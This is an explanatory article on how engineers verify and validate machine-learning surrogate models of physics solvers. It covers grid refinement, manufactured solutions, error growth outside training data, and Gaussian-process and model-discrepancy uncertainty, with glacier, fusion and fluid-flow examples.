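# Validating machine-learning surrogates and AI-generated scientific claims

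## Surrogate models and the vocabulary of verification and validation

A surrogate model, which many fields call an emulator, is a fast approximation of a slower calculation. A solver usually does the slower calculation, using physical equations to predict, for example, how ice flows, how a wing bends or whether a plasma stays stable. Researchers run the solver hundreds or thousands of times, fit a function to the inputs and outputs, and then use the function in place of the solver. They fit some surrogates directly to measurements instead. The function may be a polynomial or, increasingly, a neural network. *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (2026) describes this approach as standard practice in weather forecasting, materials science, biomolecular modelling and simulations of individual patients' hearts.

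Engineers have spent decades working out when to trust a solver's prediction, and surrogates raise the same problem in a new form. Engineers divide this work into verification (does the program solve its equations correctly and accurately enough?), validation (do its predictions match measurements well enough for the purpose?) and uncertainty quantification, or UQ (how far off could a prediction be, and from which causes?). They developed these methods for programs built from physical equations. A surrogate gets most or all of its behaviour from data, and it can go wrong outside its training regime, the range and combinations of conditions that those data cover.

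### Where the speed comes from, and who needs it

A solver is slow because it repeats the full physics calculation for every case. It divides the object into small cells and sets up an approximate equation for each. At every step of simulated time, it solves these equations together, usually by repeated correction. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* (2026), one fusion simulation with more than 2.2 billion cells took four months on 60 conventional systems and still took just over four days on 60 of Nvidia's Rubin graphics processors.

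A trained network instead performs a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, however hard the original equations were to solve. *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) treats the task as function approximation. If x(μ) is the output for inputs μ, the surrogate is a function S that is fast to compute, with S(μ) ≈ x(μ). Most of the computation moves into an "offline" stage of generating data and fitting S. For one class of instability at the edge of fusion plasmas, *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) reports surrogates that run in milliseconds and a scan of scenarios that takes seconds instead of hours, a speed-up on the order of a thousandfold.

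The gain in speed shrinks when the surrogate replaces only part of the solver. He, Perego and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Deep Neural Operator/Finite Element Method for Ice-Sheet Modeling*, simulated the Humboldt Glacier in northern Greenland with a neural network that computes the ice velocity from the ice thickness and the friction at the glacier's bed. A conventional program then uses the velocity to update the thickness. Solving the equations took 9.5 seconds per run instead of 105, an 11-fold gain, but with setup and file handling included, the gain was only about fivefold (24 seconds instead of 123). Training and testing also required 300 runs of the original solver, which at 123 seconds each comes to about ten hours, not counting the time to train the network. A study of 2,000 cases would still save time overall, because the faster runs save some 55 hours, but a study of 50 cases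 would save less time than the 300 runs took.

So surrogates make sense for tasks that call the same model again and again. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, call these "outer-loop" tasks, because a second procedure wraps around the model:

- In design, an optimiser tries a shape, looks at the predicted performance, and tries another.
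- Calibration means adjusting a model's inputs to fit observations, and it requires runs at many candidate inputs.
- Risk estimates need the most runs. The analyst draws inputs at random from their probability distributions and counts how often the output crosses a threshold. A one-in-a-thousand failure turns up about once per thousand runs, so a decent estimate of its frequency takes tens of thousands.

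Such studies may not happen without a model that takes little compute. *Optimally balancing exploration and exploitation to automate multi-fidelity statistical estimation* (2025) aimed to estimate Humboldt Glacier's average mass change between 2007 and 2100 by combining 13 ice models that differed in accuracy and in the compute they needed. It reports that the models needed too much compute for the final stage of the calculation to be carried out.

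### Where the vocabulary comes from

The United States conducted its last nuclear explosive test in September 1992. After that, the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia had to assess ageing warheads through simulation, together with smaller experiments and records of past tests. They therefore routinely had to decide how far to trust a simulation.

Other engineers were formalising the same question. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a guide for fluid-dynamics simulations in 1998, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a verification and validation committee in 2001. As ASME staff recount in Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023), the committee's members came from industry, government and academia, and its first guide, on solid mechanics, appeared by 2006. Industries kept using the terms differently,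 and the committee eventually issued a separate terminology standard, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022).

### The terms, with a bowling ball

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) illustrates most of the terms with one small example. Someone wants to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but has only a 60-metre tower. The fall time from 100 metres is the quantity of interest, the specific output on which a decision or claim depends. The model assumes constant acceleration g, so a fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds. If g is known only to lie between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, that uncertainty alone puts the fall time between about 4.1 and 5.0 seconds.

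Verification is easy here because anyone can compare the program's output with the exact answer from the formula. That comparison is rarely possible for real solvers, so engineers divide verification into two parts. In code verification, they run the program on test problems with known solutions to catch programming errors. In solution verification, they estimate the numerical error in the quantity of interest for the actual problem, where the exact solution is unknown.

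Next, the experimenters calibrate the model by timing drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, with a timing error of around 0.1 seconds, and using the results to narrow the range for g. They then validate the model by comparing its prediction for a 60-metre drop with a measurement they kept out of the calibration. The two agree well. For UQ, they carry the remaining uncertainty about g through the formula to get an interval for the 100-metre fall.

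That interval still omits the model discrepancy, which is the difference from reality that remains even with the best possible value of g. Here it arises because the model ignores air resistance, which hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds but would for a basketball. The successful test at 60 metres increases confidence in the 100-metre prediction, but the National Research Council concedes that this confidence "remains hard to quantify in any formal manner". Even in this toy problem, the difficulty is extrapolating beyond the conditions tested by experiment.

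A validation result applies to a particular quantity of interest and purpose, so "validated" alone is an incomplete description of a model. The same model of a metal part, for example, may predict average stress well and maximum stress badly. Medical-device regulation describes the purpose as the context of use, which states the question the model helps to answer and the role its output plays in the answer. Pathmanathan (2024) gives an example for the US Food and Drug Administration in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The question is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load, and the context of use is to combine simulations with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety margin. Credibility is how far the collected evidence justifies using the model in that context.

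In machine learning, validation has an unrelated meaning. Developers commonly split their data into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to help choose settings such as the size of the network, and a test set to score the finished model. All three usually come from the same source. For most surrogates that source is a solver, so a surrogate can score perfectly on its validation set without anyone having compared it with a measurement. Jakeman and colleagues warn against confusing cross-validation with validation in the engineering sense. Cross-validation rotates which part of the data developers hold out, and it estimates accuracy on data that resemble the training data. Engineering validation requires independent observations and a judgement about whether the agreement is good enough for the purpose.

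### Three gaps between a surrogate and the world

For a surrogate fitted to a solver, the total error in a quantity of interest y splits into three parts:

$$y_{\text{surrogate}} - y_{\text{real}} = (y_{\text{surrogate}} - y_{\text{solver}}) + (y_{\text{solver}} - y_{\text{exact}}) + (y_{\text{exact}} - y_{\text{real}})$$

Here y_exact is the value that a perfect solution of the solver's equations would give. The split is arithmetic, since the middle terms cancel, but each gap has different causes and needs different evidence. Surrogate-to-solver error comes from limited training data and imperfect fitting. Solver-to-equations error comes from finite cells, finite time steps and bugs. Equations-to-reality error comes from wrong inputs and model discrepancy. The National Research Council lists the last two gaps among the sources that any prediction's uncertainty must include, and notes in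 its glossary that a function fitted to model runs typically adds its own error.

A test score compares the surrogate with solver runs left out of its training data. The surrogate and the test runs both reflect the solver's errors, so the score cannot detect them. If a solver overestimates some force by 20 percent and the surrogate matches the solver to within 1 percent, the surrogate is still off by roughly 20 percent, and more training data from the same solver will not help. The surrogate's error and the solver's error can also cancel, which makes the surrogate look better than it deserves. When a surrogate is fitted directly to measurements, its test score is evidence of how well it predicts reality, but only for conditions like those measured. Errors in the measurements can also bias the fit, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points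 out for training data in general.

The glacier surrogate shows that a score may provide little information even about the first gap. On test runs, the squared error in velocity was about 0.2 percent of the squared velocity, a typical error near 5 percent. When the network's velocities were fed back into the simulation year after year, ice thicknesses stayed within 3 percent of the solver's over a century. The largest difference in mass change, the quantity that matters for sea level, was about 10 percent. He and colleagues also tried a training scheme that weighted some locations more heavily. It cut the test error by 40 percent but seemed to introduce a small bias towards underestimating mass loss. They had not established the cause, so this may be a quirk of one glacier. Still, a better score on velocity evidently does not guarantee a better answer about mass. A good average score does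 not guarantee sensible behaviour either. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) describes a surrogate with a median error of about 2 percent per step that gave badly mismatched results for a problem and its mirror image.

All the glacier figures measure agreement with a finite-element program that solves a simplified version of the equations for ice flow. Nobody can measure friction under the glacier directly, so modellers infer it from how fast the surface moves. *Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification for Ice Sheet Simulations* (2024) notes that even state-of-the-art ice-sheet models vary widely in the ice loss they project, which gives some idea of how large the third gap might be. A surrogate trained on any one of these models reproduces that model's projection, wherever it falls in the range.

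### Four domains, and less data in each

Jakeman and colleagues make 16 recommendations for practice. They use Humboldt to distinguish four domains, which are sets of conditions under which people run a model.

| Domain | What the model predicts | What modellers can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The full state of an ice sheet in simplified problems | Known solutions and benchmark problems |
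| Calibration | Humboldt's surface velocity in a steady state | Velocity measurements, used to infer bed friction |
| Validation | How fast the grounding line moved over the past decade | Independent observations, usually scarcer |
| Application | The change in the glacier's mass by 2100 | Nothing yet |

The grounding line is where the ice leaves the bed and begins to float. The physics gets more complicated and the data scarcer further down the table, and the bottom row has no data. Training uses solver runs to set the network's weights. The calibration in the second row keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the friction, which is an input, until the predicted velocities match the observed ones.

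The table also helps to separate extrapolation beyond the training data from extrapolation beyond the conditions tested by experiment. The training runs of He and colleagues start from the glacier's state in 2007 and cover 100 years under a low-emissions scenario. A forecast for 2100 under the same scenario, with friction fields like those in the training runs, stays inside the training regime, so the network only has to reproduce what the solver did in similar runs. But the forecast lies far outside the conditions tested by experiment, where the solver has no more experimental support than the surrogate. Under a high-emissions scenario, the forecast could leave the training regime as well. When the team ran both models to 150 years, past the end of the training data, the differences in thickness between them kept growing roughly linearly. Such mild growth isn't guaranteed elsewhere. Vakhshouri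 observes that for a company designing a new fusion device, every case of interest lies outside the training data of existing surrogates.

The first question is what can justify trust in a surrogate outside its training regime, where its test score does not apply and measurements may not exist. This question has become more pressing because people no longer run all the models themselves. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out complex materials simulations from start to finish. With a surrogate that takes ten milliseconds per case, such a system could generate more than eight million results in a day. A solver that takes two minutes per case could recheck 720 of them in the same time. The second question is how far the methods engineers built for predictions they could not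 test can also be used to oversee AI-generated scientific claims that people cannot easily recompute.

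## Checking a surrogate against equations and solvers

Engineers verify a solver before they validate it. Otherwise a programming error could mask a wrong physical assumption, and a good match with experiment would mean little. The standard verification methods are manufactured solutions and grid refinement. Both rely on a theory of how quickly a solver's error should shrink as its grid cells get smaller. Neural networks mostly lack such a theory, so researchers test surrogates in other ways, which tend to give weaker evidence.

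### Starting from the answer

Code verification needs problems with known solutions, but complicated equations have few of these, and those few often leave out something important. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) gives the example of fluid between two plates, one of which slides. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the friction term, a second derivative, is zero everywhere, and a program could get that term badly wrong and still pass the test.

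The method of manufactured solutions works backwards from a chosen answer. Take the equation for heat spreading along a rod, where T is temperature and α measures how readily the material conducts:

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} - \alpha \frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2} = 0$$

The tester picks a smooth function, say T = e^(−t) sin x, which doesn't need to describe a realistic rod. Substituting it into the left-hand side gives (α − 1)e^(−t) sin x instead of zero. The tester adds this expression to the right-hand side as an artificial heat source, which makes the chosen function the exact solution of the modified equation. The program then solves this equation on several grids, and the tester measures its error on each.

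The error should be roughly proportional to h^p, where h is the cell size and p is the order of accuracy, which theory gives in advance. For a second-order method, halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter. If a programmer used too crude a formula for the heat flow at one end of the rod, the results might look fine and even converge to the right answer, but the error would only halve each time. Roy recommends testing the order of accuracy over weaker tests, such as asking an expert whether the output looks right, because it can detect such mistakes. Roy gives the example of two programs for frictionless gas flow, tested on five grids from 9×9 to 129×129 points. Both were about second-order accurate, as they should be.

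Salari and Knupp write in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It generally misses mistakes that only make a program slow or prone to crashing. It also requires access to the code to add the source terms. Roy describes its use for shock waves and other abrupt changes as an open research problem.

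### Estimating an error without knowing the answer

In solution verification of a wing simulation, for example, the engineer runs the same problem on successively finer grids and checks how the quantity of interest changes.

Suppose it comes out as 0.9, then 0.975, then 0.99375, with cells half as large each time. MDO Lab's *Grid Refinement Study* gives the formula for the observed order, which compares the last two changes:

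$$p = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{0.975 - 0.9}{0.99375 - 0.975}\right)}{\ln 2} = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 2} = 2$$

Each change is a quarter of the one before. If the pattern continues, the remaining changes will add up to 0.01875 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …), or a third of 0.01875. Richardson extrapolation adds this remainder to the finest result:

$$f_{\text{limit}} \approx 0.99375 + \frac{0.01875}{2^2 - 1} = 1.0$$

So the finest grid is off by about 0.6 percent, and the engineer has learned this without knowing the answer. The observed order also helps check the estimate. If a second-order program had given p = 0.7, the grids might be too coarse, the solution might contain a shock, or the code might have a bug, and the extrapolated limit would deserve little trust. Phillips and Roy (2014) stress that the method is accurate only when the grids are fine enough for the pattern to hold.

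### Networks have no grid to refine

A neural network's error depends on the amount of training data, the size of the network and how well the training went, rather than on a cell size. Jakeman and colleagues give three reasons why convergence tests do not carry over to neural networks. First, except for particular classes of problem, nobody knows how fast a network's error should fall, so there is no expected rate to compare with the observed one. Second, there is no standard procedure for making a network wider or deeper as the data grow. Third, training adjusts the weights in small steps meant to reduce the error, and it can stall in a local optimum, in which case more data or a larger network may not help. Convergence theory does exist for some older kinds of surrogate, such as polynomial expansions and Gaussian processes (a statistical method of interpolation).

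Making a physics foundation model larger does not always reduce its error. These models are large networks that developers train on simulations of many different equations and then adapt to new problems. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five designs in three sizes each. Error fell with each increase in size in only 45 percent of the combinations of design and equation.

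A surrogate's error may not fall steadily as training data is added. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) adapted a foundation model called Walrus to a problem in which a shock wave mixes two fluids. On a scale where 1 means an error as large as the field's own variation, the model's error was 0.166 with 64 training simulations, 0.200 with 256 and 0.113 with 1,024. The researchers trained only one network at each setting, so the rise at 256 may be due to chance, and these results can't show whether it is.

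Jakeman and colleagues therefore recommend that developers refit the surrogate to different samples of training data, vary the random seed and starting weights, and report how much the error changes. They also propose a rough counterpart to a manufactured solution, in which developers generate data from a network with known, randomly chosen weights and train a second network on those data. The second network should recover the known weights, or at least the known predictions. Because it can represent the right answer, a failure points to the code or the training procedure. Developers should also repeat the sensitivity tests on realistic benchmark problems, at least for the size of network and amount of data they intend to use.

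These substitutes are useful, but they mostly measure repeatability. Twenty retrained networks could agree closely and all be wrong about a condition missing from their training data. Richardson extrapolation estimates how far a result is from the right answer, and nothing on Jakeman and colleagues' list does that for a new case.

### Checks that need no reference solution

Some checks apply to a new case because they use only the surrogate's output and known physics. One is the equation residual, which is what remains after substituting the output into the equation. For the rod, the residual is ∂T/∂t − α ∂²T/∂x², which should be zero. Solver developers use residuals to decide when to stop correcting a solution, and Roy reports that residuals track the error from stopping early very closely.

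A small residual is less reassuring for a surrogate. A rod at a uniform 20 degrees satisfies the heat equation exactly, so a network that always predicted a uniform 20 degrees would have zero residual even for a rod with one end in a fire. The check must therefore cover the starting and boundary conditions too. Even then, a small residual can accompany a large error. In a chaotic flow, a tiny early violation of the equations can grow until the predicted flow is completely different from the true one.

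Conservation laws give another check, since a surrogate shouldn't create or destroy mass, but this check can be hard to apply. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* examines a network that predicts the flow of an incompressible fluid around a cylinder, where as much fluid should leave each cell as enters it. On the coarse mesh used there, even the reference data failed the check. The cause could be the way the check approximates derivatives or a flaw in the data, and the paper does not separate the two. It could establish only that the network's imbalance stayed within about 0.8 percent of the reference imbalance. For two simpler equations, the reference data did supply a usable tolerance, and small networks failed all 24 conservation tests. The rule for incompressible fluids did not hold in a second test case, air flowing over a wing at near the speed of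 sound, because density varied by a factor of about 2.25.

The mismatched mirror images mentioned earlier come from the same study's mirror test. This is an example of metamorphic testing, which compares two runs of a program when nobody knows the right output of either. Flipping the input top to bottom should also flip the predicted flow. The median mismatch between the two predictions was 74 percent, about 34 times the network's median one-step error of 2.2 percent. The two percentages measure different things, so the researchers claim only an order-of-magnitude gap.

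The cylinder sat slightly off-centre and the mesh was not symmetric, so even a perfect network would have shown some mismatch. The researchers therefore tested the network on an exactly symmetric channel, where the mismatch was 110 percent. That channel had no cylinder and was unlike the training data, so the figure is a poor guide to errors in ordinary use. It does show that the network never learned the symmetry, which the 2.2 percent score did not reveal.

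Passing such checks proves much less than failing them. The researchers planted ten faults in the software, and their conservation, mirror and relabelling tests caught five. All three tests missed a fault that doubled the network's output, because a flow that is twice as fast everywhere can still be symmetric. A prediction that the fluid doesn't move at all would also conserve mass and have perfect mirror symmetry.

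### How much error grows outside the training data

Comparing a surrogate with its solver on conditions left out of the training data directly measures the surrogate's error relative to the solver. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) reports this comparison for 750 neural operators, networks that turn a whole input field, such as an initial temperature distribution, into an output field. The set includes 50 separately trained networks for each pairing of three designs with five equations. The three designs are the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which represents fields as sums of waves; the convolutional neural operator (CNO), which uses local filters at several scales; and DeepONet, the design behind the Humboldt Glacier surrogate, which processes the input field and the output location separately.

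Each number below is the worst error under a given kind of change divided by the error on familiar data, averaged over the 50 networks. A value of 1 means the error did not increase.

| Change from the training data | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger interaction between waves (Schrödinger equation) | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Lower viscosity (fluid flow) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Higher volatility (option pricing) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
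| New type of payoff (option pricing) | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Different grid resolution (Poisson equation) | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Longer simulated time (fluid flow) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The FNO had the lowest error on familiar data for all five equations, so a developer choosing by test score would have picked it every time. But in several rows, its error also grew by the largest factor. Comparing growth factors is slightly unfair to the FNO, since 18 times a very small error can still be smaller than twice a large one. Still, the ranking on familiar data doesn't predict which network's error will grow least outside the training regime. The viscosity row shows that leaving that regime is sometimes harmless.

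The 50 repetitions also show why Jakeman and colleagues want developers to vary the seed. For unfamiliar payoffs, the CNO's ratio had a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 7.8, so training just one network could have given a very different impression.

*Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators* (Xie and Luo, 2026) found a similar trade-off for waves travelling through a material with varying properties. The FNO's error rose sharply when the input contained higher frequencies than the training data. DeepONet deteriorated less but was less accurate overall.

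Foundation models are trained on far more physics, but in tests by Chu and colleagues they still lost accuracy outside their training settings. Their average error was 22.5 percent in the settings used for training, 28 percent for new combinations of familiar settings, 29 percent for starting conditions outside the trained range, and 43 percent when the time step between frames was outside the range. A different time step changes how far ahead the model must predict at once, but not the physics.

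Chu and colleagues also express the time-step result as a ratio of errors, with a mean of 4.75 and a median of 1.9. A few equations account for much of the difference between the two, especially the wave equation, where the error grew about ninefold. Increasing the size of pretrained models reduced the error more inside the training regime than outside it, so larger models had higher ratios than smaller ones.

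#### Longer runs

Long simulations cause trouble for nearly every model. A surrogate usually predicts a short step ahead, takes its own prediction as the next input, and repeats. Shikhman gives a bound for the resulting error. If ε is the largest error in one step, and L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the difference between two inputs, then

$$\text{error after } m \text{ steps} \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{m-1})$$

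With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is about 0.01 for L = 0.9, 0.1 for L = 1, and 2.6 for L = 1.05. So a small difference in how much the network amplifies or damps earlier errors can matter more than its one-step accuracy. The bound also assumes that ε holds at every state the run reaches, but a drifting simulation may leave the training regime even if it started well inside it.

Park and colleagues measured this drift for six models, four of them foundation models, by comparing the error over 11 early frames with the error over the full run of 46 or 91 frames. The full-run error was higher in 140 of 144 cases, with a median increase of about a factor of two. As a weak baseline, they used the field's own variation, which is roughly the error from predicting a uniform average. The error was below this baseline in 104 cases over the early frames, but in only 53 over the full run. Twelve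 runs failed catastrophically, although none had shown catastrophic error in the early frames. In four of the six datasets, the test flows had the lowest and highest Reynolds numbers (a measure of how strongly inertia outweighs friction), so the models also had to extrapolate beyond the range of Reynolds numbers they were trained on.

Better training can reduce the problem. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) runs the network on its own predictions during training and uses the solver to compute the correct next step from the states the network reaches. On three 3D problems with physical parameters outside the training range, this cut the error by 82 to 93 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

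Supplying some solver results at prediction time may also help. *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports an error of 3.7 percent within the trained range of one parameter and only a moderate increase outside it. The network received five worked examples, each pairing a coarse solution with a fine one. When the examples came from a different version of the equation, the error tripled to more than 11 percent. The network was therefore relying on solver results for the case it was predicting. This is a sensible design, but it makes the task much easier than extrapolating from the training data alone.

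All these figures depend on which quantities the researchers varied. None of the tests measured the effect of changing the object's shape, which an engineer designing a wing would want to change.

### Faster than which solver?

Some error outside the training data may be acceptable if the surrogate is much faster, but published speed-ups for fluid problems have often been unreliable. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on an equation from fluid mechanics or a related field, and 60 of them (79 percent) used a weak baseline for the comparison.

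One common mistake was timing a moderately accurate network against the very accurate solver that had produced its training data. Solvers can also trade accuracy for speed. In two dimensions, making the cells eight times as wide reduces their number by a factor of 64, and if the time steps are also eight times as long, the solver does about 500 times less work. If this coarse run is as accurate as the network, most of the claimed speed-up required no machine learning. The other mistake was choosing an inefficient solver. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven.

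Selective reporting probably made the literature look even better. Only four papers in the survey reported that machine learning did worse than the standard solver, and McGreivy and Hakim argue that negative results often go unreported.

The 2026 benchmarks described above do not show whether this finding still holds. Shikhman, Chu and colleagues, and Park and colleagues compare networks by their error, but do not time them against an efficient solver of equal accuracy. Tests of accuracy have improved, and now include unfamiliar conditions and long runs.

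The choice of baseline matters for trust as well as speed. A coarse solver and a surrogate might be equally fast and both 3 percent off, but the solver's user can estimate the error in a new case by refining the grid, while the surrogate's user would have to go back to the solver. A surrogate needs to be clearly faster to make up for that.

### When the solver is wrong as well

Every comparison in these benchmarks treats a solver's output as the truth. Roy warns that comparing one program with another cannot verify the first if nobody has verified the second, and that related programs may share the same systematic errors. Jakeman and colleagues point out that developers may choose a less accurate solver for the training data so that they can run more simulations. Park and colleagues take four of their datasets from a collection that pairs simulations with measurements of real systems, but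 they use only the simulations.

The checks that need no reference solution also cannot catch a wrong equation, which takes a comparison with measurements. The two programs in Roy's example solve the equations for a gas without friction. Those equations predict no drag on a smooth ball moving steadily at low speed, a result known as d'Alembert's paradox. A program could pass the manufactured-solution test and converge at exactly second order, and a surrogate could reproduce its output perfectly, with zero residual, conserved mass and exact mirror symmetry, but still predict no air resistance on a thrown ball.

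## What theory says about error outside the training data

Shikhman, Chu and colleagues, and Park and colleagues could measure how much error grew outside the training regime because they had solver results there. Someone using a surrogate in practice usually has no solver result for the new case. They need a way to tell whether the case lies outside the training regime, and an interval that is wide enough if it does. Theory provides both, but only under some assumption about how the unknown function behaves where there are no data.

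### What counts as outside

With one input, it is easy to tell whether a point lies outside the training data. If the training runs cover temperatures from 300 to 600 kelvin, 700 is outside. With several inputs, the usual definition of "outside" is outside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting inside the hull is called interpolation, and predicting outside it extrapolation.

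*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that this definition breaks down when there are many input variables, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. Shrinking the radius of a 100-dimensional ball by 5 percent removes 99.4 percent of its volume. Almost every new point therefore lies near the edge, where there are too few training points to surround it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) draws the same conclusion from the same geometry.

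For points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, the number of training points N has to exceed roughly

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull. This is a limit result for large d. At d = 100 it requires about 11 trillion points. Real data show the same pattern. Balestriero and colleagues reduced the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, to a few numbers each by random projection. With a million training images, 81 percent of the test images fell inside the hull when they used 10 numbers per image, 48 percent with 20, and 22 percent with 30.

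Image classifiers work well even on inputs outside the convex hull of their training data, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of accuracy. The glacier surrogate of He and colleagues is probably similar. Its input includes a whole friction field, and it had so few training runs that nearly any new field would be outside the hull, yet it predicted velocities in the test runs fairly well.

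Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the hull should not be judged on the raw inputs. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test points lie inside the hull of the training points. Balestriero and colleagues had also examined a network's internal features, but found few points inside the hull at 30 dimensions, so the answer seems to depend on the representation. According to both papers, the hull is a poor guide to accuracy, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training data was a better one.

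The hull can also include regions with no training data. Suppose a surrogate is trained on slow, smooth flows and fast, turbulent ones, but nothing in between. The transition to turbulence is still inside the hull. A distance-based definition would put it outside the training data because the nearest training run is far away. A density-based definition counts nearby training runs, so it would also exclude a case whose only neighbour is a single odd run.

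Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, give a simple bound that explains why distance matters. Let E(x) be the surrogate's error at a new point x, and E(x₀) its known error at a training point x₀. If the solver's output changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and the surrogate's by at most L₂, then

$$E(x) \le E(x_0) + (L_1 + L_2)\,\text{distance}(x, x_0)$$

With a known error of 0.1, L₁ = L₂ = 2 and a distance of 0.5, the error at the new point is at most 2.1. This bound is very loose, and in practice nobody knows L₁ outside the data. If the material melts just beyond the last training run, L₁ could be very large.

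Distance from the training data also depends on how the developer measures it. A change of 10 kelvin might matter more than a change of 10 bar, and some input changes hardly affect the output. For one chaotic equation, Nguyen and colleagues compared distances between raw inputs with distances between 16-number summaries from inside the surrogate. The summaries gave somewhat better error estimates, but there is no general rule for choosing them.

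### An interval that depends on distance

Gaussian processes use distance from the data to set the width of a prediction interval. Before seeing any data, the user assumes that the unknown function's value at each point is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that values at nearby points are similar. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the correlation between the values at two points is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the points divided by a "length scale". A short length scale means the function can change quickly.

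Now add one noise-free data point with value y₁. The standard formulas for normal distributions give the prediction at distance r:

$$\text{mean} = y_1\,e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma\sqrt{1 - e^{-r^2}}$$

| Distance from the data point, in length scales | Mean, as a share of y₁ | Standard deviation, as a share of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
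| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

One length scale from the data point, the standard deviation is back to 80 percent of σ, its value before any data were collected. At three length scales the data point has almost no influence, so the prediction is about the mean the user assumed, and the 95 percent interval is about ±2σ, also set by the user's assumptions. More training points narrow the interval between and near them, but far enough beyond the last one it returns to ±2σ.

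Software usually estimates σ and the length scale from the training data, so the interval far from the data reflects how much the function varied inside the training regime. The interval may be a reasonable guess, but it is too narrow if the function varies more outside that regime.

Neural networks can also fall back on a default prediction, without an interval to warn the user. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* reports that predictions tend towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, often one close to the single prediction that would give the lowest average error on the training set. This caution makes sense for a classifier that should hedge between labels. But a surrogate for stress in a wing would dangerously underestimate the stress if it predicted the training average for a load twice as large as any in training.

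### When the solver leaves something out

An interval from a Gaussian process fitted to solver runs leaves out the solver's own errors. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to include them, which the textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes as the canonical approach. They write each measurement z as

$$z_i = \eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where η is the solver, x the known conditions, θ the inputs to calibrate, δ the model discrepancy and ε the measurement noise.

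Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, show what happens when an analyst leaves out δ. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the numbers for their example, a simple machine that turns effort x into work. The solver assumes that work is βx, with β the machine's efficiency. The true β is 0.65, but the real machine also loses some work to friction, so it delivers

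$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

The analyst measures the machine at efforts between 0.1 and 4, fits β, and predicts the work at an effort of 6. The true value is 3.00. The intervals in the last column come from multiplying the estimates of β by 6.

| Measurements | Estimated β (standard deviation) | 95 percent interval for work at effort 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 3.03 to 3.71 |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 3.22 to 3.62 |
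| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 3.28 to 3.57 |

The interval just misses the true value with 11 measurements and misses by much more with 91, because the extra data make the analyst more certain of a wrong value. This error is hard to detect from the fit inside the tested range. O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data even to see that the machine's response is curved.

An analyst who knew the true efficiency, β = 0.65, but still ignored friction would predict 3.9, which is further off than the fitted model's 3.4. The fitted β is wrong, but it partly makes up for the missing friction. A good extrapolation needs the right model discrepancy as well as the right parameters.

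O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up and then cools again. With 91 observations from early in the process, the fitted model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 (standard deviation about 1.6) at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2.

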